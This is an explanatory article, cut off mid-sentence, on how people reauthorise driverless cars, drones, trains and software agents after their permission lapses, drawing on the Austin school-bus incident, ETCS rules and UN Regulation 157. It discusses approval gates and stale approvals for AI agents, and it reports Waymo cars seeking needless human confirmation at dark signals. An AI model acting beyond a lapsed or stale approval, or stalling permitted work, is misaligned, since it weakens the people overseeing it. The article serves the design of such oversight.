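# Human reauthorisation of autonomous systems after their authority lapses

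## What it means for authority to lapse and be restored

Autonomous systems, such as driverless cars, inspection drones and software agents that carry out office tasks, are usually permitted to act only within limits of time, place or circumstance. When a system reaches one of those limits in the middle of a task, its permission lapses, and a person may have to decide whether it can continue. This decision is called human reauthorisation. Railways have detailed rules for it, but companies and regulators are still working out rules for driverless cars, drones and software agents.

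On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi with nobody aboard was driving through Austin, Texas, when it came upon a school bus that had stopped on the other side of the road to pick up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out, and Texas law requires drivers in that situation to stop and stay stopped. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent a question to remote assistance, the staff who answer queries from driverless cars, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed it, and there was no crash.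 The investigators have not yet determined a probable cause.

The car had permission to follow its route only while no school bus was loading in front of it, so it lost permission to drive past when the bus extended its arms. After the agent answered, the software again let the car move, but the legal permission would return only when the bus switched off its signals. Nobody at Waymo could have restored it sooner.

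### Ability, permission state and legal authority

An *authorisation* is an accountable person's permission for a system to take stated actions within stated limits. Its *scope* is the set of limits on which actions the system may take, where, when, on what objects and under what conditions. For example, a train under the European control system runs on a movement authority, and the European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *End of movement authority* defines the end of that authority as the location to which the train may proceed. A *lapse* is any event after which the authorisation no longer covers what the system is doing, even if the system is working perfectly.

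Everyday talk about permission often fails to distinguish physical ability, software permission and legal authority, which were separate in Austin. The car was physically able to drive the whole time. Its software held a permission state that first kept it still and then released it. Legal authority, which belongs to people and institutions, followed Texas law throughout. Railways have a term for a train moving beyond its authority. European Union Agency for Railways' *End of authority passed without permission* covers a train that proceeds beyond a signal at danger, the end of its movement authority, or a point that someone has set orally or in writing. The rule exists because a train is physically able to do this.

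A system may also wait for permission to do something the rules already allow. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars drove through more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic signals had gone dark. The software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, so under the road rules a car that had stopped and waited its turn was presumably free to go. But Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the software sometimes requested human confirmation first. Requests piled up, some replies came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

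Some designers deliberately separate the human decision from the permission state. *Faramesh* (2026) proposes a control layer for software agents, with a gate that permits, denies or defers each action an agent proposes. A deferred action waits, often for a person to approve it. Approval changes the recorded state of the system, and the gate then evaluates the same action again under the same policy, so an approved action may still be blocked if another limit now forbids it. This protects against careless approval, but the second check is only as reliable as the recorded facts. If the record wrongly shows no active school bus, the gate will evaluate the action as if there were none.

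### Approving a system, a mission or an action

People give approval at three levels. They approve a system for use, as when a company or regulator accepts a vehicle and its software for public roads. They approve a mission or session, such as one flight or one afternoon's work in a company database. They may also approve a single action within that mission or session, such as deleting one file.

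The school bus incidents in Austin raised the question of whether Waymo's software was fit for the road, which a remote agent's answer about one bus could never settle. In December 2025, Waymo told the US road safety regulator that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software. The regulator later opened a query into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

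Approval for use mostly changes slowly, with software releases and recalls. Permission for missions and single actions runs out during the work, so reauthorisation is mainly a practical problem at these levels. How much each permission should cover is disputed. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) considers software agents whose model, memory or task changes as they run. It criticises the two common arrangements, access for a whole session because it is never reviewed, and confirmation of every action because it requires a review after every step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that frequent requests tire people and push them towards blanket "remember my approval" grants, while rare requests leave the system running on a *stale approval*, one whose supporting facts have changed since it was given.

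The levels also depend on one another. Whoever approves a mission assumes that the system running is the one somebody accepted for use. An update during the mission can make that assumption false without changing the mission's time limit.

### Four kinds of lapse

*Expiry* is a lapse at the end of a set period. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Section timer* describes a timer on one section of a train's movement authority. When the timer reaches a value defined by the trackside equipment, that section is no longer available and the authority shrinks accordingly. Authority can expire without anything having gone wrong. Because the expiry time can be known in advance, the system can plan to be finished or somewhere harmless by then, and a person can consider renewal before it is urgent. But a fixed period is a crude way to limit authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using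 AI Agents* notes that an access token, the digital key a software agent uses, may expire halfway through a job or remain valid after the job is done.

*Revocation* is the withdrawal of authorisation by a person. As the San Francisco power cut went on and city officials urged people to stay off the streets, Waymo paused its service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and then brought them back to depots in waves. The company had a reason for withdrawing authorisation and, because it could still communicate with the cars, could also tell them what to do next. A rule that every revocation must cause an immediate halt would lose that advantage.

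When a signaller must withdraw permission to move across a whole area, one option is to trip every train inside it, which applies the brakes automatically. Europe's Rail's *T64 Reducing Movement Permission by signaller action for an area* (2026) argues for lowering the target speed instead. Tripping takes control away from the drivers, wears the brakes, may damage heavy freight trains and makes restarting slower. A lower speed lets drivers avoid stopping somewhere unsuitable, which matters most when the emergency affects many trains but only a few would have reached the danger.

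*Lost contact with the operator* is an unusual kind of lapse because nobody has decided on it. The operator may be content for the work to continue but can neither say so nor step in. For drones, the connection is the command-and-control link, which the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *C2 Link policy concept for SAIL 1 to 3 consultation* (2025) describes as often a chain of a radio connection, a core network and then perhaps the public internet. Interference or an attack can break the link, so someone has to choose before take-off what the drone will do if that happens. Skydio's *Lost Link Procedures*, for the maker's X10 drone, lists settings for returning or hovering, for the wait before a return, and for landing afterwards.

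CHIRP, a British programme that collects confidential safety reports, advises drone pilots to set the lost-link action during their pre-flight checks, because hovering suits some situations and returning home suits others. CHIRP's *Drone FEEDBACK Edition 14* (2025) includes a report of a drone that climbed into overhead power lines during what looks like an automatic return. The Civil Aviation Authority had left its own policy on lost links to a separate consultation.

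In the remaining kind, *failure of a condition*, a fact the permission depended on stops being true, or stops being known to be true. In the Austin example, the car needed either a correct finding about the bus or to wait until the bus had finished loading. A longer permission would not have helped, and the car's link to Michigan was working.

Different kinds of lapse can trigger the same first response. According to the European Union Agency for Railways' *Degraded situations (DEG)*, a train trips if its equipment fails to read an expected balise (a transponder on the track) or if no safe radio message arrives in due time. The brakes respond the same way in both cases, but the driver sees either "Balise read error" or "Communication error". Using one response for the machine and separate labels for the people who have to resolve the problem seems sensible where stopping is tolerable. A single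 event can also involve more than one kind of lapse, as in San Francisco, where uncertainty at individual junctions was followed by a company-wide withdrawal.

### Reset, automatic resumption and reauthorisation

After its authority lapses, a system enters a *fallback state*, the restricted behaviour it must adopt, such as stopping, holding position or returning. Under US weapons policy, a weapon system's fallback is to end the engagement or seek further input from its operator. A system can leave the fallback state in several ways that look identical from outside.

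A *reset* clears a stop or a fault condition but does not by itself permit the system to resume. *Reauthorisation*, or re-approval, is a new human decision after the lapse that lets the system resume stated actions. The European railway rules treat these as separate steps. To restart trains that have been held, the signaller must issue an authorisation for train movement and also revoke the order that kept them standing, if one is in force. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots that run on learned models, makes the same distinction, stating that a robot should resume only after the condition is resolved and its authority is renewed.

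*Automatic resumption* is a system's return to its earlier actions without a new human decision. This is sometimes acceptable. If the car in Austin had waited until the stop arms folded and then driven on unprompted, nobody would have minded. Automatic resumption is a problem when the system resumes because the symptom has gone but the reason for the lapse remains, or when the software resumes by default and nobody chose that behaviour.

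In real procedures, the line between reauthorisation and automatic resumption can be unclear. DroneUp's *Loss of RPIC control station link*, an archived manual page, covers a delivery drone that loses contact with its remote pilot. If the pilot re-establishes the link within 45 seconds, the checklist entry is to continue the mission; otherwise the pilot opens a console on a tablet and selects a return to home. Continuing the mission is a reauthorisation if the pilot looks at where the drone is and could choose otherwise. If "continue" only describes what happens once the signal is back, the drone has resumed automatically with a person watching.

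The Austin case is harder still, because it is difficult to point to anyone who decided that the car should pass the bus. The agent's only contribution was a wrong answer to a question of fact, but that answer had the effect of a re-approval, and the car moved.

### Re-approval without manual control

A lapse also differs from a handover of manual control, though the two can happen together. In a handover, a person takes over the steering or the flight controls, whereas the person who restores permission after a lapse may never operate them.

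Waymo's remote staff mostly work in this second way. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that they do not watch vehicles continuously but respond to specific requests from the software, which can use or reject their advice. About 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, too few to drive most of the fleet remotely. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that only a US-based Event Response Team, which handles crashes and safety incidents, could move a stopped vehicle. By contrast, Tesla's remote staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on answers from seven companies.

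Remote driving and remote assistance have different requirements. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and says nobody has established a comparable figure for remote assistance. It also asks whether a slow connection gave the agent in Austin an outdated picture. That probably isn't the whole explanation, since the bus was already stopped with its signals on when the car pulled up. For a yes-or-no approval, the larger risk is probably that the person misreads the scene or does not realise what the vehicle will do in response to the answer.

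Whether such staff exercise control depends on the definition. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reviews a definition from management research, in which control is the capacity to start, limit or end action. The paper itself defines control as operational and taking place before or during a system's deployment, while oversight comes afterwards or belongs to policy and governance. Under either definition, an agent whose answer releases a stopped car has some control, even without steering it. Waymo would reply that the software can refuse bad advice, and all seven companies gave Markey's office similar assurances, but in Austin the software did not refuse. An *operator*, the person who supervises a system while it runs, is not necessarily entitled to reauthorise it, and an organisation that treats every reply as mere advice is likely to leave that entitlement vague.

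### An invented example: eight inspection drones

In a hypothetical fleet, one operator supervises eight drones that inspect power lines. Each drone is authorised to fly in one corridor for 30 minutes. A data link connects it to the operator, and the link can fail. After its authorisation lapses, the drone can hover, return to its base or land.

Acceptance of this model of drone for inspection work is the approval for use. The 30-minute flight is the mission. A closer pass at one cracked insulator, if the rules require a separate yes for it, is a single action. All four kinds of lapse can befall the same flight:

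| Kind of lapse | In the drone example |
|---|---|
| Expiry | The 30 minutes end with two pylons still to inspect |
| Revocation | The operator withdraws permission because a helicopter needs the airspace |
| Lost contact | The link drops behind a hill |
| Failure of a condition | A repair crew enters a corridor that was supposed to be empty |

Suppose the link drops and the drone hovers. When the signal returns, the operator clears the warning on the screen, which is a reset. If the drone then flies on towards the next pylon without the operator's approval, it has resumed automatically. If it waits until the operator has checked the corridor, the battery and the time left, and has approved the remaining pylons, the operator has reauthorised it without taking manual control.

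Hovering drains the battery, returning may take the drone across the wires, and landing may put it on a road or in a field of cattle. The operator also has seven other drones to watch, and a single failed radio mast could cut the links to all eight.

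## Choosing what ends an authorisation and how long it lasts

Each of the eight inspection drones may fly for 30 minutes in one corridor, so its permission ends when the time runs out or the drone leaves the corridor. Both are *triggers*, events that end an authorisation, and whoever writes the rule can choose others. The table applies eight triggers to the drones. A false trigger here is one that ends the permission although the facts that justified the permission still hold.

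| Trigger | What it protects against | What it misses | How a false trigger shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Facts going out of date without anyone noticing | A repair crew that arrives a minute after approval | The operator checks the corridor and finds nothing different, or a wrong clock ends the flight early |
| Place | Work spreading beyond the corridor that somebody checked | A hazard that enters the corridor | A poor satellite fix puts the drone outside while the camera shows it inside |
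| Number of actions | A repeated error, such as 20 close passes at the wrong distance | One pass that does the damage by itself | Retries of a single failed pass use up the allowance |
| Lost contact | Flying on when nobody can step in | A working link to an operator who is looking elsewhere | The link drops behind the same hill on every flight and returns within seconds |
| Degraded sensing | Acting on facts the drone can no longer check | A sensor that is wrong but reports no fault | Low sun sets off the camera alarm at the same hour each day |
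| Change of task | A permission for one job stretching to cover another | A job that keeps its name while its risks change | Visiting the same pylons in a new order counts as a new job |
| Change of software | Different behaviour from the behaviour somebody approved | A changed setting or map that leaves the version number alone | A correction to the screen layout grounds the fleet |
| Change of operator | A newcomer inheriting a permission without knowing its reasons | The same operator, tired or distracted | A dropped login looks like a handover |

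A trigger for ending an authorisation works only if something can detect it. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual paper on running operations with generative AI, proposes expanding a system's autonomy only when each safety requirement has a measurable signal, an action chosen in advance and clearly assigned responsibility for problems. Time, place and counts are easy to measure, but a change of task often isn't. A drone can't detect that its task has changed from "inspect the line" to "find out where the smoke is coming from", so the rule needs an observable substitute, such as any edit to the flight plan.

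For automatic driving on European railways, the European Railway Agency's *ETCS control elements (CNT)* lists the events that close the data session between a train's automatic driving equipment and its counterpart beside the track. The session closes when the journey ends, the rear of the train leaves the area, the driver's cab closes, the train's running number or length becomes invalid, the train enters certain modes such as shunting, or the trackside equipment sends a request to close it. Equipment can register all of these events, but they are stand-ins for the facts that matter. A closed cab is a good sign that the driver has left, but the trigger would presumably miss one driver replacing another while the cab stayed open.

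False triggers are most awkward when degraded sensing causes them, because the sensor that might show the trigger is false is the one in doubt. Trains establish where they are by reading balises on the track. The European Union Agency for Railways explains that a large metal object in the track can set off an alarm that reports a malfunction in the train's balise equipment, and that the train reacts if the alarm persists. Location records would help identify whether the track or the train is the likely cause, by showing whether many trains raise the alarm at one spot or one train raises it everywhere.

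The railway rules also prevent some false triggers in advance. A missed balise does not count as an error if, under certain conditions, the train correctly reads a duplicate in the same group. The driver's display has a symbol showing that the reaction to the balise alarm is inhibited. Inhibiting the reaction is reasonable where a known piece of metal can set off the alarm, but the train would then not react to a real fault at the same place.

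For software, the usual signal is a version number. For example, a train trips if its system version is incompatible with the equipment beside the track. This check would miss an update that changed how the system behaved but remained compatible, which is a larger problem for software agents.

### How a train's authority runs out

The European Train Control System (ETCS) combines several of these triggers in one permission. This account follows the European Union Agency for Railways' *Generic ETCS Driver's Handbook*, whose second version (2025) covers equipment built to the latest specification, 4.0.0. The handbook restates the binding rules for drivers without adding to them, and the agency warns that it may contain errors.

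A movement authority consists of one or more sections of track, and it ends where the last section ends. In ETCS level 2, a trackside computer called the radio block centre is in continuous radio contact with the train. Onboard equipment supervises the train's speed and can apply the brakes, but the driver or the automatic driving equipment controls the traction power. According to *Systematic Cybersecurity Risk Analysis of European Rail Traffic Management System* (2026), a movement authority can be extended but not revoked, and shortening it requires the train's cooperation.

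The section timer is valuable because the signaller can plan on getting a section back even if the radio fails. Suppose an authority covers sections A, B and C, and the timer on C runs out before the train gets there. The authority now ends at the boundary between B and C, and nobody has to reach the train by radio at that moment. The driver sees the change on the display and can run on to the new end. For urgent cases there is also an emergency stop order, which brakes the train as hard as possible to a standstill, but it works only if it reaches the train.

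A separate timer measures how long the train has gone without a safe message from the radio block centre. The train reacts when this time exceeds a limit in seconds, the European Union Agency for Railways' *T_NVCONTACT*. The limit is a *national value*, which each country or network sets for itself, and the specifications for the register of railway infrastructure include it as an entry. It does not apply in a radio hole, a stretch of line that the railway has identified as having no coverage, so the expected silence there does not cause a false trigger.

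The reaction is also a national choice, and the European Union Agency for Railways gives three options:

- **No reaction.** The train carries on. A network that chooses this is presumably relying on the end of the existing authority to stop the train.
- **Service brake.** The train slows under its ordinary brakes. If a new consistent message arrives, the brakes release. If the train comes to a stand without a new authority, the equipment shortens the old one to the train's current position, and the driver needs the signaller's permission to go further.
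- **Trip.** The emergency brake stops the train, and the driver and signaller have to go through a longer procedure.

Under the service brake option, the train can resume automatically if contact returns while it is still slowing. It continues under the authority it already holds. This seems acceptable because that authority had not ended and the train has just received a message from the equipment that issues authorities. Once the train has stopped without a new authority, a person has to decide whether it can proceed.

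After a trip, European Railway Agency's *Trip / Post Trip (TR)* and the handbook's chapter on degraded situations require the following:

1. The driver sees the reason for the trip and must assume that there is real danger. While the train is in trip mode, the driver has no responsibility for its movement.
2. Once the train is at a standstill, the driver acknowledges a flashing symbol. In levels 1 and 2 this releases the emergency brake. It is a reset, and the train still has no permission to go forward.
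3. The driver reports to the signaller. If an emergency makes it necessary, the driver may first reverse, but the brakes come on again if the train exceeds a nationally set distance.
4. The signaller decides whether the train can move and under what restrictions, withdraws any order that is holding it, and authorises the driver to restart. To continue in the same direction, the driver must have a European Instruction 2, a formal instruction for this purpose.
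5. The driver presses Start. The button works only if the train is at a standstill, its data are valid, its communication session is open and no emergency stop is outstanding.
6. In level 2, the radio block centre may send a full movement authority or propose a more restricted mode, such as one in which the driver is responsible for the movement.

If the radio still isn't working, the driver can't finish the procedure this way, because Start needs an open session. The driver then tells the signaller and asks to pass the end of the authority. The European Railway Agency's *Authorising the passing of an EOA (OVR)* requires a European Instruction 1 for that particular end point, a check of the speed limit and the use of an override function. The override makes the driver fully responsible for driving the train. The instruction is itself an authorisation. The European Railway Agency's *ERTMS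 Operational Principles and Rules* (2015), an earlier edition of the rules, listed a written order to pass the end of an authority as one way to permit a train to move, alongside a proceed signal and a movement authority.

The override ends as soon as a set time passes, the train covers a set distance, the train passes the old end point, a stop order or a new authority to proceed arrives, or the equipment switches to certain other modes. If it ends before the train reaches the old end point, the driver has to use the function again. The railway thus sets tight limits on an exceptional permission, in effect restricting it to one end point, because a single override does not carry the train past a second.

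### Setting the period

Since ETCS leaves its contact limit to national judgement, it offers no number to copy. A designer has to ask how quickly the facts behind an approval change. Suppose they change at random, at an average rate of λ times an hour. The chance that nothing changes in a very short time *dt* is 1 − λ*dt*. Multiplying these chances together over a whole period *T* gives e<sup>−λT</sup>, so the chance that at least one change has happened by the end of the period is

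1 − e<sup>−λT</sup>.

For the drones, take λ = 0.2 an hour, or one change per corridor every five hours on average. The change might be a repair crew arriving or a crane going up beside the line. If all eight drones are always in the air, the result is:

| Period | Chance that the facts have changed by its end | Approvals for eight drones |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 9.5% | 16 an hour |
| 15 minutes | 4.9% | 32 an hour |
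| 7.5 minutes | 2.5% | 64 an hour |
| 3 minutes | 1.0% | 160 an hour |

For short periods, the chance of a stale approval is close to λT, so halving the period roughly halves that chance but doubles the number of approvals. At 64 an hour, the operator would face one every 56 seconds, which is probably too fast for anybody to check a corridor properly. With a 7.5-minute period, 97.5% of those checks would find that nothing had changed.

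A designer can also calculate the period from the acceptable risk. If *p* is the largest acceptable chance of a change during the period, then T = −ln(1 − p)/λ. Accepting a 5% chance gives a period of about 15.4 minutes.

The right value of *p* depends on which risk matters. The percentages in the table give the risk at the end of the period, when it is highest. On average, an approval is stale for 4.8% of a 30-minute flight, or just under a minute and a half. With 7.5-minute periods, the average falls to 1.2%. But the operator has eight drones, and if their corridors change independently, the chance that at least one approval is stale is 55% after 30 minutes and 18% after 7.5 minutes. Someone accountable for any collision should probably look at the fleet figure.

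The formula assumes that the facts were correct when the period began, that changes occur independently at a steady average rate, that a changed fact stays changed, and that the person re-approving notices whatever has changed. Fairly ordinary situations violate these assumptions.

Relying on old evidence is probably the easiest failure to overlook. The period should run from when somebody observed the corridor, which may be well before the operator gives approval. If the operator approves a 7.5-minute period using a picture that is already ten minutes old, the chance that the corridor will have changed by the end of those 7.5 minutes is 5.7%, more than double the figure in the table.

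The rate may also vary through the day. If crews tend to set out at the start of a shift and λ rises to 1 an hour, the chance of a change is 39% within 30 minutes and still 12% within 7.5 minutes. The formula doesn't apply to planned changes, because they aren't random. If a crew is due at 10:00, the permission should end before then.

Changes may also happen together, which the calculation for independent changes does not account for. If storms reach all eight corridors at once, it is less likely that at least one drone is flying on a stale approval at a given moment, but when one is, all eight approvals are stale and the operator has to deal with them together.

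Someone also has to estimate λ, often from very little data. Four changes in 20 hours of observation would give 0.2 an hour. The usual 95% confidence interval for a count of four runs from about 1.1 to 10.2, so the true rate could plausibly be between 0.05 and 0.51 an hour. For a 30-minute period, the chance of a change would then be between 3% and 23%. The formula is still useful for comparing periods, but I would distrust any rule that used its output, to a decimal place, as a measure of safety. The formula also counts every change equally, whether a crane or a parked van has appeared in the corridor.

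### Combining fixed periods with events

A fixed time limit works without detecting any change in conditions, but it can leave a permission in force after conditions change. If a crane goes up one minute into a drone's 30-minute permission, the drone can keep flying for another 29 minutes on an outdated approval. An event trigger can end the permission at once, but only if something detects the crane.

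Suppose the drones' cameras catch 80% of changes immediately, and each drone also raises a false alarm every two hours on average. The rate of undetected changes falls from 0.2 to 0.04 an hour. With a 30-minute period, the chance of an undetected change by the end is 2.0%, slightly lower than the 2.5% for a 7.5-minute period without the cameras. Each hour, the operator handles 16 scheduled approvals, four false alarms and one or two real alarms, a total of about 21 instead of 64.

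Dropping the fixed period would save the 16 scheduled approvals, but missed changes would build up. If no alarm prompted a fresh look at a corridor during an eight-hour shift, there would be a 27% chance of an undetected change there by the end. The cameras may also miss the same kind of change every time. They cannot detect that a landowner has telephoned to withdraw consent, and a camera that has failed unnoticed leaves the same log as one that has seen no changes. The fixed period limits how long such gaps in detection can last.

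The railway's limit on radio silence usefully combines a time limit with an event. Each safe message restarts a fixed period, so silence that outlasts the period counts as an event. A designer can apply the same idea to a detector by ending the permission if the detector's regular "working normally" signal stops. This covers a detector that has stopped working, but not one that is working and monitoring the wrong thing.

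Some permissions don't need a time limit. Approval for a drone to make one close pass at one insulator ends when the drone has made the pass, although a time limit is still sensible if the drone might wait an hour before starting. For continuing work, there is a strong case for setting both a time limit and an event that ends the permission.

### Re-approving the system itself

Approval to use a system also goes out of date, though more slowly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers this approval in control CA-6 of its catalogue of security and privacy controls, which federal agencies use. FedRAMP's *Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring (CA)*, from the US government's programme for authorising cloud services, reproduces the May 2026 version. Under CA-6, a senior official must authorise the system before it begins operating, and the organisation must update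 the authorisation at a frequency it sets for itself.

CA-6 requires periodic reauthorisation but lists no events that would bring it forward. By contrast, CA-1, in the same family of controls, requires organisations to review their policies both at a set frequency and after events that they define. Events affect authorisation mainly through CA-7, which covers continuous monitoring. Under CA-7, an organisation chooses what to measure and how often, and plans its response to the results. It must also monitor for changes as part of its risk monitoring, and FedRAMP adds rules on giving notice of significant changes.

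Continuous monitoring can replace much of periodic review. According to NIST's commentary on CA-6, reproduced in CSF Tools' *CA-6*, officials issue ongoing authorisations based on evidence from monitoring, and a robust monitoring programme reduces the need for separate reauthorisation. An older wording on STIG Viewer, a reference site for security requirements, went further by allowing continuous monitoring to satisfy a three-year reauthorisation requirement without a separate process.

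Monitoring replaces the periodic gathering of evidence. The current commentary, which Open Security Architecture also reproduces, still has an official make reauthorisation decisions and recommends basing them on monitoring results, partly to save money. For the drone fleet, a monthly record of link failures, position errors and software versions could replace a large inspection every three years, but an accountable person would still have to read it and decide whether this model remains fit for the work. The record would also cover only what somebody had chosen to measure. If nobody logged how close the drones came to the wires, years of monitoring would not reveal that the distance was shrinking.

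## Setting what the system may do without authority

A trigger determines when an authorisation ends, but somebody still has to choose the fallback state that follows. Stopping is often the right choice for a robot arm bolted to a factory floor, but other machines can be more dangerous stopped than moving.

### Why stopping can be unsafe

A drone that hovers over a road until its battery runs out will come down in traffic. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway becomes an obstacle for the drivers behind it. A machine holding a steel beam may drop the beam if it cuts power, and if it freezes instead, the beam stays hanging over anyone working below.

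*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* argues that no single response is safe for every robot. An immediate stop may suit a stationary arm but endanger a robot that is balancing, carrying a person or holding something hot. The survey suggests alternatives such as a controlled retreat, setting the load down or briefly holding steady. It also recommends running balance, load support and braking on the machine itself, so they keep working when the network fails or an authorisation is out of date. These are design proposals without test results, but the reasoning is hard to fault, since a machine that needs a remote server's permission to keep its grip will drop its load when the server goes down.

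### A method for choosing the fallback state

The designer can start by listing everything the system does while it works, including actions that people tend to overlook, such as gripping, balancing and showing warning lights. For each action, the designer then asks whether the system can halt it at once, must finish it or may continue it without authority. The three machines above might be sorted like this:

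| Machine | Halt at once | Finish | Still permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone over a road | Inspecting and filming | Crossing the road | Steering, avoiding obstacles, landing |
| Car in a fast lane | Overtaking, speeding up | A lane change already under way, if the gap is still clear | Steering, braking, moving to a safer place to stop |
| Machine holding a beam | Lifting, swinging towards the building | Lowering the beam to a clear spot | Gripping, braking, sounding an alarm |

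The "finish" column needs the most careful wording, because almost any task can be described as unfinished. "Complete the current operation" could let the machine place the beam in the building, which it no longer has permission to do. "Lower the beam until it rests on the ground and the cable is slack" is better because a sensor can detect when the task is done.

The next step is to set a deadline for reaching the fallback state, working backwards from whatever would make that state unreachable. For a drone, this is usually the battery. If *E* is the flying time left when the authority lapses, *R* the time needed to return, *L* the time needed to land and *m* a reserve, the longest safe hover is

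*H* = *E* − *R* − *L* − *m*.

Suppose each inspection drone can fly for 45 minutes on a full battery. At the end of its 30-minute authorisation, it has 15 minutes left. If it is at the far end of its corridor, the return takes six minutes and the landing one, and the company wants five minutes in reserve. The drone can then hover for at most three minutes. If it were instructed to hover until the operator replied, a longer wait would use up the reserve and then the charge it needs to return and land.

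The designer should also check that the fallback doesn't depend on whatever has just failed. A drone that has lost its satellite fix can't reliably follow a route back to base, so it needs another way to land. The survey recommends that a robot accept a task only if it has the resources for both the task and a safe recovery. The drones should therefore not take off unless their batteries can cover the inspection, the hover, the return and the reserve.

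### How an automated car hands back the driving

The UN rules for automated lane keeping let a car drive itself within a lane while a person sits ready to take over. They apply to motorway-type roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The regulation came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to it. The account below follows *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023), which includes the amendments of 4 January 2023.

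1. **The car detects a reason to hand back.** It may be approaching its exit, or it may have met roadworks, bad weather or a fault. An unfastened seat belt also counts, as does a driver who leaves the seat for more than a second. If the car's monitoring can't confirm that the driver is available, the car gives a warning, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds the car must ask the driver to take over.
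2. **The car asks the driver to take over.** The request combines a visual signal with a sound or a vibration. Any film or game on the car's own displays stops. Within four seconds the request must become more insistent and, unless the car is stationary, include a vibration.
3. **The car keeps driving while it waits.** It may slow down, but it should not normally stop during this phase.
4. **The driver takes over.** The driver can do this by steering, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. Taking hold of the wheel is also enough if the monitoring confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by looking at the road ahead.
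5. **If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre.** This can start no earlier than ten seconds after the request, except that a severe fault can justify starting immediately.
6. **The car comes to a standstill.** It should choose the stopping place that reduces risk most in the circumstances, such as a hard shoulder, and change lanes to reach it if it can do so safely. Otherwise it stops in its own lane. The hazard lights come on, and the car should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared.
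7. **The system switches off.** The car must not move away without manual input, and the driver can reactivate the system only after a new engine start.

The system must therefore wait at least ten seconds before starting the manoeuvre, except after a severe fault. Whether a driver absorbed in a film can respond in that time is a separate question.

When the car knows about an event in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must make its request early enough to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. The car must therefore make its request at least 524 metres before the exit, or earlier to brake more gently. At 60 km/h the distance is about 201 metres. These figures assume the car holds its speed throughout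 the ten seconds.

The regulation also addresses the fast-lane problem by letting manufacturers offer automated driving above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre. The car may still stop in a live lane if changing lanes would be more dangerous.

The restart is a reset that leaves the system off by default. The driver reauthorises the system by deliberately switching it on again, which is possible only under the usual conditions for activation. The driver must be seated, belted and available, the road and weather must be suitable, the self-check must succeed, and the car must have a working data recorder and no relevant fault. These conditions don't require anyone to find out why the driver failed to respond the first time, so a driver who fell asleep could apparently restart the engine, look alert and switch the system back on.

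The rules are less strict after an emergency manoeuvre, which the car performs when a collision is imminent. The system keeps operating once the danger has passed, and a car that has braked to a standstill may drive off again by itself. This is consistent with the stricter rule for minimum risk manoeuvres, because avoiding a collision is part of the driving the car is already authorised to do, whereas a minimum risk manoeuvre follows a driver's failure to respond to a request to take over.

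### The new UN regulation on automated driving

As of early October 2026, a broader UN regulation on automated driving systems has not yet replaced these rules. The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted it on 24 June, and an official of the responsible working party expected it to take effect in January 2027, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of the parties object, it will count as adopted after six months and enter into force the same day.

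The Council of the EU listed Regulation 157 among the regulations that the forum might amend at the same June meeting, so manufacturers should check for later amendments before relying on the timings above.

The new regulation takes a different approach to approval, relying more on a manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The drafting group's co-chair gave this explanation, according to meeting records in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The rules set out when a car must reach a "mitigated risk condition" but not how it must get there or what the end state must be, according to proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Under this guidance, the car should finish fully stopped with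 its parking brake on.

This flexibility suits vehicles that differ widely, but it leaves more of the choice of fallback to manufacturers. SAE, an engineering standards body, pointed out one consequence in *ADS* (2026), its comment on the reporting rules: manufacturers need not report a car that stops in an unsafe location, a term the regulation does not define. A car that stops just beyond a blind bend may therefore count as having reached its fallback state, and the regulator may never hear of it.

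The drafters also left unresolved some differences between automated features that need a person ready to take over and those that don't. SAE argued in *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) that both kinds must aim to stop in a safe place that complies with traffic rules after leaving their permitted operating conditions. A proposal made a few days later, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), was to drop an explanation of how the two kinds might differ, because the group had not fully explored the question.

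One proposal on GlobalAutoRegs would allow Level 3 systems, which rely on a person to take over when asked, to be switched on again only after the powertrain is restarted. This would keep the existing restart requirement, but the proposal does not establish what the final text requires.

### What drones do when the link fails

A car on a motorway usually has a person in the driving seat, but a drone that loses its link depends on the fallback somebody chose before take-off. US and EU aviation authorities build on this preparation in different ways.

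In the US, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long stressed predictability for air traffic controllers. Under its handbook for controllers, a larger drone that carries a transponder may send the code 7400 when its control link fails. The sequence is then roughly as follows:

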